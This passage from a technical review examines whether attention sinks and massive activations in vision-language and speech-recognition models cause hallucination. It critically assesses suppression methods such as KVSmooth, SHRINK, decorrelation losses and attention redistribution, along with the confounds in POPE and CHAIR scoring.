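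In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's massive activation appears at layer 6, where its value jumps from 20 to 13,440. Image token activations are still small at that layer. At layer 16, $w_{\max}$ is about 79,600, and the image token that is about to change has a typical cosine of 0.28 with the trigger. The formula gives about 6,200, close to the typical measured value of 6,092. The next closest image token has a cosine of 0.02, which gives only about 32 because the formula squares the cosine.

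Between these two layers, the image token depends on the text sink. In eight of the nine models where the visual activation forms later than the text one, the image token that will become the visual sink directs between 51% and 79% of its attention to the text sink. Blocking that attention let in content from other image tokens and removed most of the token's alignment with the trigger. In six models, the massive activation then appeared on at most 5% of the images that normally had one. Pixtral-12B is the exception because its text and visual activations both form at layer 2, so there is no earlier text sink.

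The tokens that develop massive activations tend to have the least in common with the rest of the image. The researchers measured this by projecting each token's vector onto the average of all the others, before the language model had processed any of them. In the nine models with more than a handful of examples, the token that later became a sink had a projection in the lowest tenth on 43% to 97% of images, compared with 10% by chance. This measure predicted sinks better than whether the patch showed background. In one photograph, two patches of sky looked alike, but only the one with less in common with the rest of the image became a sink.

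Visual massive activations are also unstable. Adding strong random noise to the images raised the share of POPE questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B had one from 8.0% to 76.5%, while accuracy fell from 89.0% to 78.0%. Poor image quality can therefore increase both sinks and errors, so comparing correct and incorrect answers could wrongly suggest a causal link between the two. Switching between two software implementations of attention also changed the result on up to 35 of 200 questions, though it never moved a model from one group to the other.

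### The language model and its visual training

Visual sinks hold 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to the language model, because the two models share a vision encoder but the first is built on Qwen2.5 and the second on Qwen3. The gap also appeared on the two sets of larger images in HR-Bench, with shares of 7% and 41% on one set and 4% and 28% on the other.

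This comparison rules out the encoder as the only cause, but it involves just two models, which may also differ in training. The language model's family does not reliably predict visual massive activations either. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has them on about half of the images, whereas the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions have none.

Visual training also affects how often visual massive activations appear. Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-8B all use the same language model, Qwen3-8B, but have these activations on 12.7%, 61.7% and 100% of images, respectively. Training can also prevent them. When Ngnawé and colleagues fed LLaVA-OneVision-7B's image tokens to the original text-only version of its language model, massive activations appeared on 85% of images, compared with none in LLaVA-OneVision-7B itself.

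The researchers also tried to predict which models would have visual massive activations from the text-only language model alone. Both of their rules correctly predicted none for InternVL3.5-1B, but wrongly predicted them for InternVL3-14B. The language model seems to provide the layer that can produce the activation, while visual training determines whether any image token triggers it.

### Which earlier findings this affects

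Only seven or eight of the 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B meet the concentration criterion used in Kang and colleagues' VAR method, and these receive the most attention of any image tokens. VAR's results on that model therefore concern a small, distinctive group of tokens, even though their activations do not meet the stricter criterion.

The concentration criterion marks 99% of image tokens as sinks in Qwen2-VL-7B and 100% in InternVL2-8B. VAR selects only heads that give enough attention to non-sink image tokens. If nearly every image token counts as a sink, almost no head qualifies and VAR does almost nothing. This may be why it reduced CHAIR-S by just 0.4 and 0.6 points on these models. However, Ngnawé and colleagues applied the criteria only to the deeper 60% of layers, so VAR could still have had an effect in the earlier ones.

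The same problem may explain why Jung and colleagues counted about half of the tokens from each clip as sinks in their audio-visual study. They also used the concentration criterion, and one of their main models was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, in which 98% of image tokens meet that criterion.

The deletion test by Fan and colleagues avoids this problem because it used LLaVA-1.5-7B, where the criterion is selective. However, they report that the language model largely ignores encoder sinks, whereas Luo and colleagues found that each one received over seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token in the same model. If Fan and colleagues are right, encoder sinks are not attention sinks in the language model, and we can infer little about the language model's own sinks from evidence that encoder sinks contain useful information. Measuring both groups of tokens at the same layers, with the same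 prompts, should settle this.

Much of the evidence in this debate comes from LLaVA-1.5. Kang and colleagues' masking test, Fan and colleagues' deletion test, the penalty on inert tokens, and much of the probing of what sinks contain all used LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ngnawé and colleagues note that earlier studies examined visual massive activations in only one or two models each, mostly LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 is one of the few models where the concentration criterion marks a small group of tokens, so it is a poor guide to how that criterion works in other models.

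The experiments on each side also used different models. Kang and colleagues tested VAR on six models. Ngnawé and colleagues also examined four of these, none of which had visual massive activations. All four full-attention models with strong sinks in the key-editing study had them. Visual sinks could therefore matter in one group and not in the other. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because masking visual sinks and penalising inert tokens made little difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B too. A more direct comparison would be to edit the keys of visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B and measure POPE and CHAIR before and after.

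Outside researchers cannot check whether closed models have visual sinks, because every criterion based on activations, keys or attention requires the model's internal values, which they can get only when the developer releases the weights. They can still measure how often a closed model hallucinates, but only its developer can check whether sinks are involved. Ngnawé and colleagues studied 25 models, all of them public. They also had to leave out models trained on text and images together from the start, because these have no separate text-only version to compare.

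## Whether suppressing extreme activations reduces errors

Some researchers try to reduce errors by suppressing massive activations directly, instead of moving attention away from the tokens that carry them. The largest reported improvement comes from speech recognition. When researchers removed visual massive activations in vision-language models and tested them on hundreds of images, the answers almost never changed.

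### Sinks that appear during fine-tuning

*Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-AVSR, a model that transcribes speech from sound, video of the speaker's lips, or both. To save computation, the model averages neighbouring audio or video tokens before passing them to a Llama language model. A compression rate of 5 turns five tokens into one.

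The language model already had a sink at its first token. Fine-tuning on speech added more sinks at tokens with little content, such as the markers at the start and end of the audio and video. Between the first and last layers, every sink had massive activations and no other token did. The new sinks had these activations in the same channels as the first token, and their hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's.

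To test whether this direction matters, the researchers rotated hidden states:

$$h_i \leftarrow \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{h_r}{\lVert h_r \rVert} .$$

The rotation keeps the length of token $i$'s hidden state $h_i$ but gives it the direction of a reference token $r$'s hidden state. Rotating two of the new sinks towards the nearest ordinary token removed both the massive activations and the extra attention. Rotating an ordinary token towards the first token gave it massive activations and extra attention.

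The test shows how these sinks form but not whether they cause errors, because Anand and colleagues report no error rates for it. Even if they had, the rates would be hard to interpret, because the rotation replaces everything the token's direction encodes.

### The decorrelation loss

To find out whether the model does better without the new sinks, Anand and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning:

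$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i,\,l} \cos^2(h_i^l, h_0^l) .$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the transcript, and $h_0^l$ is the first token's hidden state at layer $l$. The sum covers every later token $i$ at every layer except the first and last, and $M$ is the number of terms. The decorrelation loss $R$ is the average squared cosine similarity between the first token and each later token. If 2 of 100 later tokens have a similarity of 0.95 at every layer in the sum and the others have a similarity of 0, $R$ is only about 0.018, but a weight $\lambda$ of 100 raises its contribution to 1.8.

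Training with this loss removed the new sinks and their massive activations but left the sink at the first token. The table shows the word error rate, the standard measure of transcription errors.

| Input | Compression rate | Without the loss (%) | With the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Sound | 16 | 4.83 | 3.91 |
| Sound | 32 | 12.92 | 11.50 |
| Lips | 1 (none) | 25.84 | 25.63 |
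| Lips | 5 | 45.19 | 34.08 |
| Both | 1 for each (none) | 2.26 | 2.22 |
| Both | 4 for sound, 2 for video | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Both | 16 for sound, 5 for video | 4.15 | 3.72 |

The error rate for lip-reading at high compression fell by about a quarter, while the gains at low compression were close to zero. Anand and colleagues suggest that sinks do more harm when compression leaves few informative tokens to compete with them. This is plausible, and the uncompressed lip-reading result partly supports it. That model got about a quarter of the words wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, but the loss barely helped. Sinks therefore can't be a major cause of lip-reading errors in general.

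The way the researchers chose $\lambda$ makes the smaller gains hard to trust. They tried 10, 100 and 10,000 and reported the results for whichever value worked best, without mentioning a separate validation set. If they chose $\lambda$ on the test data, the results are biased in favour of the loss. Picking the best of three training runs could easily produce a gain of 0.04 points, though probably not one of 11 points.

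The loss also pushes every token, not only the sinks, away from the first token's direction, which could improve fine-tuning in other ways. Penalising similarity to an unrelated direction would help test this. Anand and colleagues compared their loss with Attention Calibration, a method that takes attention from sinks in selected heads but leaves the massive activations in place. For sound at a compression rate of 32, Attention Calibration lowered the error rate by only 0.11 points, compared with 1.42 points for the decorrelation loss. The difference could mean that the activations matter more than the attention, or that the loss helps for reasons unrelated to either.

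### Why word error rate does not measure hallucination

The word error rate counts the changes needed to turn the model's transcript into the correct one:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}} .$$

If a speaker says ten words, the word error rate is 20% whether the model misses two or adds two that nobody said. Only the second error resembles a hallucination. In many lip-reading errors, the model misreads real evidence by confusing words that look alike on the lips, such as "bat" and "mat". Counting added words separately would be more informative, but it still would not show whether a model describes objects absent from an image.

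### Small image changes that create or remove massive activations

Ngnawé and colleagues experimented on the ten vision-language models in which they had found visual massive activations. They first tested whether changing the image could switch the activations on and off. Their attack uses the model's gradients to find small pixel changes that turn image tokens towards or away from the trigger, the direction that sets off the activation.

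Changing each colour channel by at most one brightness level out of 255 was usually enough to create or remove a massive activation. In eight models, this change created one on 53% to 100% of the images that had none. It removed existing ones on 95% to 100% of images in those eight models and in Pixtral-12B. Molmo2-8B needed larger changes.

The models' yes/no answers stayed the same in 93% to 100% of attempts, although the attack did nothing to preserve them. In one open-question example, InternVL3.5-14B still answered "cheese" after its massive-activation ratio rose from 204 to 19,628.

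Accuracy changed somewhat more on open-ended questions. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, it fell in seven of nine models and rose in two, with changes ranging from −4.9 to +1.3 points. Most of these figures combine images where the attack created an extreme activation with images where it removed one. The altered pixels could also affect the answer directly.

Ordinary damage to the images changed more answers than the attack did. Ngnawé and colleagues applied six kinds of damage, including noise, blur and stronger compression, to the images for 200 questions per model. Across 12,000 runs, the damage created a massive activation 3,152 times and removed one 476 times. Depending on the model and the type of damage, 73.5% to 96.5% of the yes/no answers stayed the same. The attack targeted the activations directly but changed fewer answers, so most of the changed answers here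 probably came from the image damage itself rather than the change in activations.

### Preventing the activation

A second experiment tests this more directly by stopping the activation from forming. At the layer where it would appear, Ngnawé and colleagues removed the trigger from the input to the feed-forward part:

$$x_i' = x_i - (t \cdot x_i)\, t .$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state of image token $i$ and $t$ is the unit vector in the trigger's direction. The edit applies to every image token, but only the feed-forward part receives the edited version. The original hidden state still passes to the next layer, so the edit is much gentler than zeroing a massive activation after it has formed. For a typical image token, the feed-forward output barely changed.

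On POPE questions, the edit eliminated visual massive activations in six of the ten models and made them 45% to 81% less common in the other four. It also removed every dominant visual sink, except in Pixtral-12B.

In the eight models other than Molmo2-8B and Pixtral-12B, the edit left 1,599 of 1,600 POPE answers unchanged. Many of these images produced no massive activation, so the total somewhat overstates the evidence. But the models' individual rates imply that about 610 of the 1,600 runs had one, and that the edit removed it in about 500. If these activations often caused the models to report absent objects, far more than one answer should have changed.

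The edit also helps explain why noise increases both massive activations and errors. The table shows results for five models on 50 POPE questions each, so each question accounts for 2 percentage points.

| Model | Runs with a massive activation: clean, noisy, noisy with edit (%) | Accuracy: clean, noisy, noisy with edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58, 98, 0 | 86, 80, 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12, 88, 0 | 84, 76, 78 |
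| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46, 72, 0 | 84, 80, 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52, 100, 0 | 86, 80, 80 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 16, 80, 36 | 88, 66, 68 |

Noise made massive activations more common and answers less accurate in all five models. Removing the activations restored at most one correct answer per model, so they were mostly a symptom of the noise. The same happened on 40 images that the attack had altered for Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy fell from 88% to 78% after the attack and stayed at 78% after the edit removed the activations.

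### Captions and the Pixtral exception

POPE answers are short, so Ngnawé and colleagues also had each model caption 300 images and scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches human-written captions. In the same eight models, the edit changed the score by at most 0.010. Between 79% and 87% of the captions stayed identical, compared with 81% to 89% when the researchers removed a random direction. Most of the wording changes therefore probably had little to do with massive activations.

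Suppressing the extreme activations in Molmo2-8B left only 53% of captions unchanged, compared with 88% for a random direction. But the CIDEr score rose by only 0.008, and no POPE answers changed. The activations evidently affect how this model words its captions, but there is no sign that they make the captions worse.

The Pixtral-12B results are the best evidence in these experiments that suppression might reduce errors. The edit raised the model's POPE accuracy from 77.0% to 82.0% and its VQAv2 accuracy from 61.9% to 64.5%. About 7% of its 200 POPE answers changed, which implies roughly 12 corrections and 2 new errors. Its CIDEr score rose from 0.125 to 0.283, and also rose when the attack removed the activations by changing the image.

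There are several reasons for caution. On the smaller set of 50 questions, accuracy on clean images fell from 80% to 78%, and the changes on damaged images ranged from −2 to +4 points. Pixtral is also unusually sensitive to edits at this layer, since removing a random direction changed 37% of its captions. CIDEr can give a long, accurate caption a low score because the human captions are short, so a change in style could raise the score without any change in hallucination.

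The trigger edit left Pixtral's visual sink in place on every image, so any improvement came from something else. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed the visual sinks by editing their keys, Pixtral's accuracy on questions about visual details stayed at 50%. Measuring CHAIR on Pixtral's captions with and without the trigger edit would show whether suppressing the activations reduces hallucination in this model.

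### Moving extreme values out of the image

Vision encoders also produce tokens with extreme values, which can become encoder sinks. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced these values to a small set of neurons. In the OpenCLIP encoder, fewer than ten neurons at one layer were consistently much more active at the extreme tokens.

Setting such neurons to zero reduced OpenCLIP's image classification accuracy by about 20%. The researchers therefore added an empty token, called a register, to the input and moved the neurons' high activity there. The register then held the extreme values, and classification accuracy stayed the same. The encoder seems to need the extreme values somewhere, but not on an image patch. The drop from zeroing also suggests that crude removals, such as zeroing part of a text sink's key, can lower accuracy by themselves.

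They then added a register to the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B but did not pass it to the language model, which therefore received image tokens without the extreme values. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. The score on HallusionBench, the only one of the eight designed to measure hallucination, rose from 28.6 to 29.4. The other seven scores rose or fell by at most half a point, so the 0.8-point gain could easily be noise.

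This result also bears on whether the language model needs the information in encoder sinks. In another encoder, DINOv2, the register held about as much information about the object in the image as the extreme tokens had. If the same is true in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, the language model did about as well without direct access to that information.

### How KVSmooth works

Jiang, Chen and colleagues' method, KVSmooth, reduces hallucination far more than any of these edits. It makes the key and value vectors of each word the model generates differ less from those of the word before.

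The method is based on the idea that some tokens average over too much of the preceding text and image. Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that the resulting hidden state is a blur that matches many later queries, so the token becomes a sink and passes on distorted information. They measure how widely a new token $t$ spreads its attention at each layer by its entropy:

$$z_t = -\frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_j \alpha_{tj}^h \log \alpha_{tj}^h .$$

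$H$ is the number of heads, and $\alpha_{tj}^h$ is the attention that token $t$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$. The entropy is zero if each head attends to a single token, and it increases as the attention spreads out. KVSmooth then takes three steps at each layer from 3 to 31:

1. It compares the new token's entropy with those of the latest 15 tokens, including the new one. The share with lower entropy becomes the smoothing strength $\lambda_t$.
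2. It keeps $\lambda_t$ within 0.2 of a fixed reference value, which is 0.9 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.7 for InstructBLIP and 0.5 for MiniGPT-4.
3. It mixes the token's key and value with the stored ones from the previous token:

$$k_t \leftarrow (1-\lambda_t)\,k_t + \lambda_t k_{t-1}, \qquad v_t \leftarrow (1-\lambda_t)\,v_t + \lambda_t v_{t-1} .$$

If 12 of the 15 tokens have lower entropy, $\lambda_t$ is 0.8, and the new token keeps 20% of its own key and value. The smoothing happens after the layer has computed the new token's attention output, so it affects only later tokens.

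### KVSmooth's results and the role of sinks

The table shows CHAIR-S for 500 images, with, in brackets, F1 for the objects mentioned. The fixed version uses the same smoothing strength for every token.

| Model | Unmodified | Fixed smoothing | KVSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.8 (77.5) | 36.2 (79.2) | 18.2 (79.2) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 (69.9) | 23.0 (71.3) | 17.0 (71.7) |
| InstructBLIP | 61.4 (71.6) | 47.8 (74.1) | 42.2 (75.1) |

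F1 rose in all three models, so the captions did not become more accurate just by leaving out real objects. KVSmooth increased the time per token on LLaVA-1.5 by only about 10%.

On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell in all three models. In LLaVA-1.5, for example, it fell from 27.3% to 18.7%. MiniGPT-4's share fell from 65.3% to 39.6%, but its CHAIR score, the percentage of mentioned objects that were invented, rose from 15.3% to 17.8%. It also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects, 59.5% instead of 63.3%.

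Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that their method's advantage over fixed smoothing shows that it identifies the tokens that cause hallucination. But they chose the fixed strength that gave the highest F1 rather than matching the full method's average strength. They also found that stronger smoothing steadily lowered CHAIR-S while F1 barely changed. The fixed version may therefore have done worse simply because its smoothing was weaker.

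KVSmooth is also less selective than it sounds on LLaVA-1.5. With a reference value of 0.9, the smoothing strength can't fall below 0.7. Of the 15 possible ranks in the comparison, the lowest 11 all give 0.7, and the highest gives 0.93. Even the tokens ranked least like sinks keep only 30% of their own keys and values. A better control would assign the same strengths to tokens at random. If CHAIR-S stayed near 18%, the choice of tokens would hardly matter.

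It is also unclear how well entropy identifies sinks. Entropy measures how a token spreads its own attention, whereas a sink is a token that receives attention from others. Jiang, Chen and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between entropy and attention received. If they did not subtract the average from each quantity first, this would mean little, because two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Jiang, Chen and colleagues also describe the link between entropy and hallucination as causal, but their evidence is a weak correlation between entropy and the scores of hallucinated objects.

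In another ablation, most of the benefit required smoothing tokens' values, which changes what they pass on, as well as their keys, which determine how much attention they attract. Smoothing only the keys lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 41.8% to 35.6%, about a quarter of the full reduction, and raised it on InstructBLIP from 61.4% to 73.2%. This suggests that the benefit does not come mainly from reducing attention to sinks, since smoothing the keys alone should then have been enough.

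This fits the researchers' theory that sinks pass on distorted information. It also fits a simpler explanation, that smoothing weakens the influence of all recently generated text and so makes the model rely more on the image, whose keys and values stay the same. KVSmooth does not measure or target massive activations, so its success is not evidence that suppressing them helps.

### Models trained without sinks

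All of these methods modify or fine-tune a model that has already learned to use sinks. Testing a model that never develops them would avoid this problem. A model that lacks only visual massive activations isn't enough, because it can still have a text sink with massive activations, as LLaVA-1.5-7B does. That model has no visual massive activations by the strict criterion and still hallucinated in 45% of its captions in tests by Kang and colleagues, so visual massive activations can't be necessary for hallucination.

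Gated attention can prevent text sinks as well. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), each head's output $o_i$ passes through a learned gate $g_i$ that depends on the current token:

$$o_i' = g_i \odot o_i .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means the gate multiplies each number in the output separately. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink to absorb spare attention. Language models trained with this gate on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. The gates were also sparse, meaning they often shut off much of the output.

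*ZetaGPT* (2026) describes a language model with gated attention and cites the reported link between sinks and hallucination when explaining its choice of gating. This link is a reason to try gating, but not evidence that gating reduces hallucination. No published study seems to compare hallucination in multimodal models with and without gated attention.

Existing models are a poor substitute for such a comparison. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder and differ in their visual sinks, but any difference in hallucination could still come from their language models or training.

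To test this properly, researchers would train two language models from scratch on the same text, one with gates and one without, then give both the same vision encoder and visual training. They would first need to check that the gated model has no text or visual sinks and no massive activations, since visual training can create new sinks. They could then compare POPE scores, as well as CHAIR scores for captions of similar length that mention a similar share of the real objects. Training each model several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

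Gating can also make a language model generally better, which might reduce hallucination for reasons unrelated to sinks. A third model could control for this by using gates that add similar flexibility but leave the sinks in place. If the model without sinks were the only one to hallucinate less, that would be strong evidence that sinks contribute to hallucination.

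## Whether better scores show that sinks were the cause

Until someone trains matched models with and without sinks, most of the evidence will come from methods that edit an already trained model. Such a method can target sinks and still improve the score for another reason, such as increasing the image's influence on the output, changing how often the model answers yes, or shortening its captions.

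### What happens when only the sink loses attention

Lowering a sink's attention score does not change how the other tokens compete with each other. For any two tokens $j$ and $m$, the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{im}} = \exp\left(\frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

Removing a sink doesn't change the ratio between a head's other attention weights, because the sink's score affects them only through their shared denominator, which cancels out of the ratio. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on a sink, 0.3 on the image and 0.1 on the text. Without the sink, the image gets 0.75 and the text 0.25, which is still three to one.

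Removing the sink does change the head's output. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output becomes 2.5 times as long but keeps its direction, so the head has more influence on the hidden state. A head that attends to irrelevant text is amplified as much as one that attends to the right part of the image. If the sink's value vector is not small, the output's direction also changes.

Removing the sink can also shift the balance across heads. Suppose a second head puts 0.2 of its attention on the sink, 0.1 on the image and 0.7 on the text. Without the sink, the image gets 0.125 and the text gets 0.875. Summed over the two heads, attention to the image rises from 0.4 to 0.875, while attention to the text rises only from 0.8 to 1.125. The image gains on the text overall, although the ratio between them does not change within either head.

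Methods such as VAR and AttnReal change the ratio of image to text attention because they move attention from sinks to the image. If the first head's sink loses 60% of its weight and the image receives all of it, the image has 0.66 and the text 0.1, a ratio of 6.6 to one. The higher ratio could improve the score by itself.

### The sink's key and the SHRINK edit

In *Beyond the Sink Token*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) asked whether the direction of the sink's key also affects the competition between other tokens. In each model, they studied the most-attended token in the fixed text before the image. Its key is the same for every input because nothing that varies comes before it.

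Let $u$ be the unit vector in the direction of the sink's key. Every other key $k_j$ has a component $k_j \cdot u$ in this direction, which can be positive or negative. Zhu and colleagues doubled this component for one image token at a time. When it was positive, attention to the token rose to between 3 and 10 times its original level, depending on the model. When it was negative, attention fell to between 2% and 13% of the original. Random edits of the same size multiplied attention by at most 1.8. The effect depends on the sign because most queries point partly in the sink's direction, so a larger positive component raises a token's attention score and a more negative one lowers it.

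Their method, SHRINK, reduces this component in all visible keys, including the sink's own:

$$k_j' = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot u)\,u .$$

The strength $\beta$ is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the value vectors stay the same. SHRINK edits only heads that put at least 20% of their attention on the image, or at least 20% on the question and answer options. Unlike an edit to the sink alone, it changes the ratio between two other tokens:

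$$\Delta \log \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{im}} = -\beta\,\frac{q_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(k_j - k_m)\cdot u .$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3, the query's part of the formula, $q_i \cdot u/\sqrt{d_k}$, is 2, and the components are −0.5 for an image token and 1.5 for a text token. The logarithm of the ratio of the image token's attention to the text token's then rises by 1.2, which multiplies the ratio by about 3.3. If the image token had three times as much attention as the text token before, it now has about ten times as much.

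### Where SHRINK's gains come from

Averaged over nine benchmarks, SHRINK raised accuracy by 5.1 points on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.5 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 on Gemma-3-4B. The gains were smaller on POPE, the only one of the nine built to measure hallucination. In these tests, the models reasoned in writing before they answered, and a response without a clear final answer counted as wrong. The table compares the responses with and without SHRINK, and splits each change on POPE between questions where at least one of the two responses lacked a clear answer and questions where both had one. The last column gives the change from applying the same kind of edit to the sink's key alone.

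| Model | POPE accuracy (%) | Change (points) | Part with an unclear answer | Part with clear answers | Sink-only edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 61.2 → 63.1 | +1.9 | +1.99 | −0.05 | +0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 80.9 → 81.9 | +1.0 | +1.50 | −0.49 | +1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 → 86.5 | +0.2 | +0.03 | +0.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84.3 → 84.2 | −0.1 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
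| InternVL3-8B | 88.2 → 87.6 | −0.7 | −0.48 | −0.18 | 0.00 |

On the two models that improved by a point or more, the whole gain came from questions where the model's answer was unclear. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave no clear answer in 29.2% of its POPE responses without SHRINK and in 26.8% with it. When Zhu and colleagues asked the same model for the answer directly, it scored 88.1% and SHRINK added only 0.06 points. When all five models were tested this way, each model's average change over the nine benchmarks was between −0.23 and +0.10 points. So SHRINK mostly helped models finish an answer in the required format, and there is little sign that it helped them see which objects were present.

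In the Gemma heads that SHRINK edited on POPE questions, attention to the sink fell from 22.8% to 2.5% and attention to the image rose from 36.1% to 49.8%, but accuracy did not improve. The comparison is not exact, because the heads that met the 20% rule could differ between the two runs. Even so, if the sink had been crowding out attention that the model needed to give the image, we would expect a change this large to improve accuracy.

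Zhu and colleagues also shrank other directions. Over the nine benchmarks, shrinking the sink's direction raised accuracy by 4.6 points on LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 3.6 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, while shrinking random directions changed it by less than one point either way. But each edit removed the same fraction of a key's component along the chosen direction, and that component is usually much smaller for a random direction than for the sink's, so the random edits were probably smaller. Shrinking the direction of the average query, a tougher comparison, raised accuracy by 2.5 and 2.3 points, more than half the gain from shrinking the sink's direction.

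### Replacing the attention step in other methods

Zhu and colleagues then put key edits inside two existing methods, GIFT and ACG. GIFT maps the image regions that gain attention as the model processes the important words in the question, then increases attention to those regions. The key-edit version instead changes each image token's component along the sink's key, by an amount that depends on the map. ACG computes each layer's attention output a second time without the image, then moves the original output away from the second one. In the key-edit version, the second computation includes the image but uses edited keys.

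The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on two versions of POPE and on AMBER's yes/no questions. Zhu and colleagues tuned the original methods as well as the edited ones.

| Model | Unmodified | GIFT | GIFT with key edit | ACG | ACG with key edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.6 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 79.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 79.2 |
| BakLLaVA-7B | 73.3 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

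The key edits did about as well as the steps they replaced, but they did not always transfer to other tests. On MME, for example, LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy was 80.3% with the original ACG and 72.8% with the key edit. Zhu and colleagues picked these models and benchmarks after exploratory runs, and even the original methods gave little or no gain on LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

Two versions of ACG improved accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B by about the same amount but shifted attention in opposite directions, so a better score reveals little about the mechanism. The original method raised attention to the sink from 37.1% to 39.5% and lowered attention to the image from 8.7% to 6.5%. The key-edit version lowered attention to the sink to 33.8% and raised attention to the image to 13.2%. These figures describe attention before ACG's final push, which could itself strengthen the image's influence. Even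 so, someone who saw only the key-edit figures might easily conclude that moving attention off the sink had reduced hallucination.

### How yes answers affect POPE scores

POPE accuracy can also improve because a model changes how readily it answers yes. Half of POPE's questions are about objects in the image, so we can work out both kinds of error from the accuracy $A$ and the share of yes answers $Y$:

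$$\text{yes when present} = A + Y - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{yes when absent} = Y - A + \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

Accuracy can rise even when a model hallucinates more objects. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) tested contrastive decoding, which compares the model's prediction with one from a degraded input, such as a noisy image. On one POPE set, Visual Contrastive Decoding raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 87.1% to 88.6% and its share of yes answers from 39.2% to 46.4%. These figures imply that the model found 85.0% of the present objects instead of 76.3%, but that its rate of hallucinated objects rose from 2.1% to 7.8%.

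Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods. One told the model to answer yes if possible, and the other changed close decisions to yes. Both raised POPE scores about as much as contrastive decoding did. This matters for sinks because some methods, including the one in *Look Clearly Before Answering*, combine a sink edit with contrastive decoding.

Changing sinks can also change how often a model answers yes. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied all the tokens before the image in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which include the text sink. In the last eight layers, they took all the attention away from these tokens and divided it between the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had. The table shows the effect on the three parts of POPE, in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the formulas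 above.

| POPE questions | Accuracy | Yes answers | Yes when present | Yes when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 82.2 → 85.1 | 57.9 → 45.5 | 90.1 → 80.6 | 25.7 → 10.4 |
| Popular | 88.0 → 87.8 | 52.1 → 42.9 | 90.1 → 80.7 | 14.1 → 5.1 |
| Random | 90.4 → 88.7 | 49.7 → 42.0 | 90.1 → 80.7 | 9.3 → 3.3 |

The model hallucinated fewer objects in all three parts, but it also missed about twice as many real ones. Accuracy rose only on the adversarial questions, where the unmodified model answered yes too often. We would expect most of this pattern if the model had simply become less likely to answer yes. A gain of a point or two on POPE, like most of VAR's, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of yes answers.

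The effect was larger on HallusionBench, where the unmodified model answered yes to 90% of the questions although yes was correct for only 42%. Redistribution raised accuracy from 45.6% to 53.3%. Removing the same attention from the sink without giving it to other tokens had almost no effect (45.7%). This makes sense if the removed tokens had small value vectors, because redistribution then mainly increases the magnitude of the rest of each head's output. Sending all the attention to the question worked better than sending it to the image (58.0% against 51.5%), so the gain did not depend on the model attending more to the image.

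Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to these early tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of the image and question, and that it says yes by default when the summary is not enough. If so, redistribution should help with any question that depends on fine detail. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar images, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.0% for yes/no questions but only from 68.9% to 69.3% for questions with options A and B. Redistribution also changed the model's answer from yes to no when it was asked whether a pizza with strawberries was a normal scene, but the model had already called the topping unconventional while answering yes. Redistribution seems to have changed whether the model said yes or no more than it changed what the model could tell about the image.

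The intervention also transferred poorly. The same redistribution gave no consistent gains on LLaVA-1.5-13B and never more than 0.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

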